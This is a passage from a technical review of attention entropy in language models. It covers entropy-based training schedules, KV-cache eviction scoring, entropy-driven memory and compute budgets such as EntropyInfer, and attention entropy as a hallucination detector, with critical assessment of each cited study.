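It is unclear how much of the gain comes from entropy. Emphasising low-entropy tokens throughout gave an average of 34.3, and emphasising high-entropy ones gave 35.8. Starting with high-entropy tokens and ending with low-entropy ones gave 36.9, almost as much as the main schedule, although the AIME score fell to 3.8. Much of the average gain may therefore come from changing the weights over time. Running the same schedule with entropy values shuffled among the tokens would test this.

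Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Training on only the first fifth of each answer almost failed, and training on only the last fifth did better but remained well below training on the full answer. Grouping tokens by loss instead of entropy produced different results. The difference between the low- and high-entropy groups persisted when they changed how the loss was averaged.

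Their checks on the definition of entropy are less decisive. Under every definition, the low-entropy tokens had more concentrated attention and the groups remained distinct during training, but ranking tokens by entropy to form the groups almost guarantees this. They didn't retrain the model with groups based on the other definitions, so we don't know whether the training results depend on the definition used.

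This study measures entropy for the tokens the model is updating rather than the tokens it attends to, so a token's entropy doesn't show how much later tokens depend on it. Li and colleagues likewise warn against using attention entropy as a standalone importance score.

### Trimming the cache by attention

When a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with every token, so long texts require a lot of memory. Many methods save memory by evicting the cache entries of tokens that seem least important.

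*DepthKV* (2026) describes the scoring rule of an early method, H2O, which adds up the attention each token receives from later ones:

$$I_j = \sum_{i > j} a_{ij}.$$

The tokens with the highest totals stay in the cache. This favours early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them. If attention were uniform in every row for a 1,000-token text, the first token would score 6.5 and the 500th only 0.69. Other methods avoid much of this bias by counting attention from recent tokens only. SnapKV uses a window at the end of the prompt, and *R-KV* (2025) uses the latest tokens during generation.

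Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe objected in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) that scoring a token's importance by attention alone ignores its value vector. Their method multiplies the token's attention score by the sum of the absolute values of its value vector's components. They tested it with LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B on 16 long-text tasks, and it outperformed attention-only scores on a wide range of them.

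In the four-token head, a cache that scores tokens by attention weight times value-vector length would give S a score of zero and evict it first. But eviction removes a token's key as well as its value vector, and removing S's key changes the output far more than removing any other token's key. A cache therefore has to keep attention sinks regardless of their value vectors.

Suppose we keep S and have room for one more token. If we choose by attention alone, we keep B, and the output becomes (0.18, 0). If we also take value length into account, we keep A, and the output becomes (0.25, 0), which is closer to the original (0.35, 0.05). Value lengths therefore help us choose among the ordinary tokens, but the sink needs separate treatment.

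*SelKV* (2026) uses value vectors in its scores for the same reason as Guo and colleagues, but the benefit doesn't appear in every method. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value vector lengths varied by a factor of nearly 100, but after testing scores with and without them, it concluded that attention alone was reliable for its method. This may be because attention and value length often favour the same ordinary tokens, or because other parts of a method compensate for a poor score.

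Cache experiments test how much a model depends on cached tokens by removing their keys and value vectors and measuring performance. But they remove many tokens at once and are designed to preserve the model's answers at a given memory limit. A good result shows that the model can do without the discarded tokens as a group, but not that the scores rank individual tokens correctly.

### Dividing memory and computation by entropy

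Entropy can help decide how much of the cache to keep, rather than which tokens. A head that attends to one token needs only a small cache, while a head that spreads its weight may need a larger one. AdaKV therefore gives more memory to heads with dispersed attention. *CAKE* (2025) divides memory between layers instead. It sets each layer's share while the model processes the prompt and keeps the shares fixed during generation.

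In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use entropy mainly to reduce computation while the model reads the prompt. They call a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds 0.00001 nats in a given text, which leaves less than a millionth of the attention weight for all tokens except one, and dynamic otherwise. The same head can be rigid in one text and dynamic in another, so they classify heads as the model runs instead of in advance.

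Calculating the full attention matrix to obtain its entropy would defeat the purpose. Their system, EntropyInfer, therefore divides the text into segments and estimates one entropy value $e_i$ for each. A rigid head gets a fixed base budget $B_h$, which limits how much of the text each segment can attend to. A dynamic head starts with the same budget, then adjusts it:

$$B_i = B_{i-1} + 0.5\, B_h \left( \frac{|e_i - e_{i-1}|}{e_{i-1}} - 0.4 \right).$$

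The budget increases by 30% of the base if entropy doubles from one segment to the next, and decreases by 15% of the base if entropy changes by 10%. The rule responds to changes in entropy, so a head that is always diffuse gets no extra budget. The budget appears meant to stay between one and three times the base, although the printed formula for these limits always gives three times the base.

EntropyInfer labels heads "rigid" or "dynamic" based on estimated attention, which may differ from the actual weights. For each segment, it takes the largest and smallest value of every query and key component, and these may come from different tokens. The printed algorithm also omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. For keys with 128 components, this makes the logits about 11 times as large, which lowers the entropy. Some heads may look rigid only because of how their attention is estimated.

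EntropyInfer also delays trimming the cache until the model has written a few tokens, then uses their attention to decide what to keep. CritiPrefill is another method that skips part of the attention calculation, but it gives every head the same budget. The next table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 48.94 | 48.82 |
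| SnapKV | 47.66 | 47.43 |
| AdaKV | 47.68 | 47.51 |
| CritiPrefill | 48.32 | 47.34 |
| EntropyInfer without cache trimming | 48.91 | 47.98 |
| EntropyInfer | 48.55 | 47.68 |

Xu and colleagues also report that the system runs up to 2.39 times as fast as full attention on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The average scores obscure a large loss on one task that requires finding a passage, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 100 with full attention, SnapKV or AdaKV, but 91.5 with EntropyInfer.

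The comparison with CritiPrefill is the most relevant to entropy, because CritiPrefill and EntropyInfer both estimate attention in blocks. Without cache trimming, EntropyInfer scored about 0.6 points higher than CritiPrefill on both models. Some of that gain could come from giving dynamic heads larger budgets rather than from using entropy to assign the budgets. A fair test would give both methods the same total budget.

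### Entropy as a sign of failure

Abnormal entropy may also indicate that a model is encoding its context badly. As evidence, Li and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' *Attention Entropy Is a Key Factor* (2025). That paper studies parallel context encoding, in which a model processes parts of a text separately before later tokens draw on all of them.

Splitting the text into eight parts, each with its own first token, may give a head eight sinks instead of one. Dividing a sink weight of 0.70 equally among them adds $0.70 \ln 8$, or 1.46 nats, to the entropy, even if the weights on all other tokens stay the same. Entropy could also rise because the head fails to concentrate on a relevant passage. Measuring entropy with and without the sinks would help distinguish these causes.

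Several recent studies use attention entropy to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or that the source material doesn't support. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measures the last token's attention entropy in the first block, averaged over heads. On HaluEval-QA, where the model receives a passage containing the relevant facts, hallucinated answers had higher entropy. Using entropy to detect them gave an AUC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.87 for every model tested.

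The paper explains that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the last token of a longer answer can attend to more tokens, which raises entropy in a first layer with diffuse attention, regardless of the answer's content. If hallucinated answers in the dataset tend to be longer, length could account for part of the result. The method also failed to generalise to datasets without a supporting passage, so it doesn't detect false statements in general.

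Other studies report smaller gains over existing detectors. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) combines attention entropy with a measure of how information flows out of tokens. This improved AUC by about 3.4 points on average over the chosen baselines, but that figure doesn't isolate entropy's contribution.

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) computes the entropy of a model's attention over segmented regions of an image and uses it to detect when the model describes objects that aren't there. On descriptions of 1,000 images, its AUC was 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.749 and 0.747 for the best baseline for each model. The baselines include several measures of uncertainty in the model's output, so attention seems to add some information, though not much beyond the strongest baseline.

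Attention-based detectors can also lose their advantage when the data change. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tests a broader set of attention features on models that process speech. These features beat measures of output uncertainty on recordings similar to the training data but did worse than those measures on noisy telephone calls.

Output uncertainty is also easier to obtain than attention entropy. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande et al., 2026) combines the average and maximum entropy of a model's next-token predictions to detect hallucinations, which requires only one run and no access to attention weights. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this method performed best among single-run methods that don't use the model's internals, and was statistically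 indistinguishable in performance from methods that generate several answers. A detector based on attention entropy has to improve on this to justify the extra work of recovering the weights.

A hallucination detector based on entropy can work even if entropy has no effect on the answer. A difficult question might both spread the model's attention and make an error more likely. Forcing attention to concentrate wouldn't then correct the error. To test whether entropy affects hallucination, one could change the temperature of selected heads on the same questions and count the errors. Even if errors fell, this test wouldn't show which tokens had made the difference.
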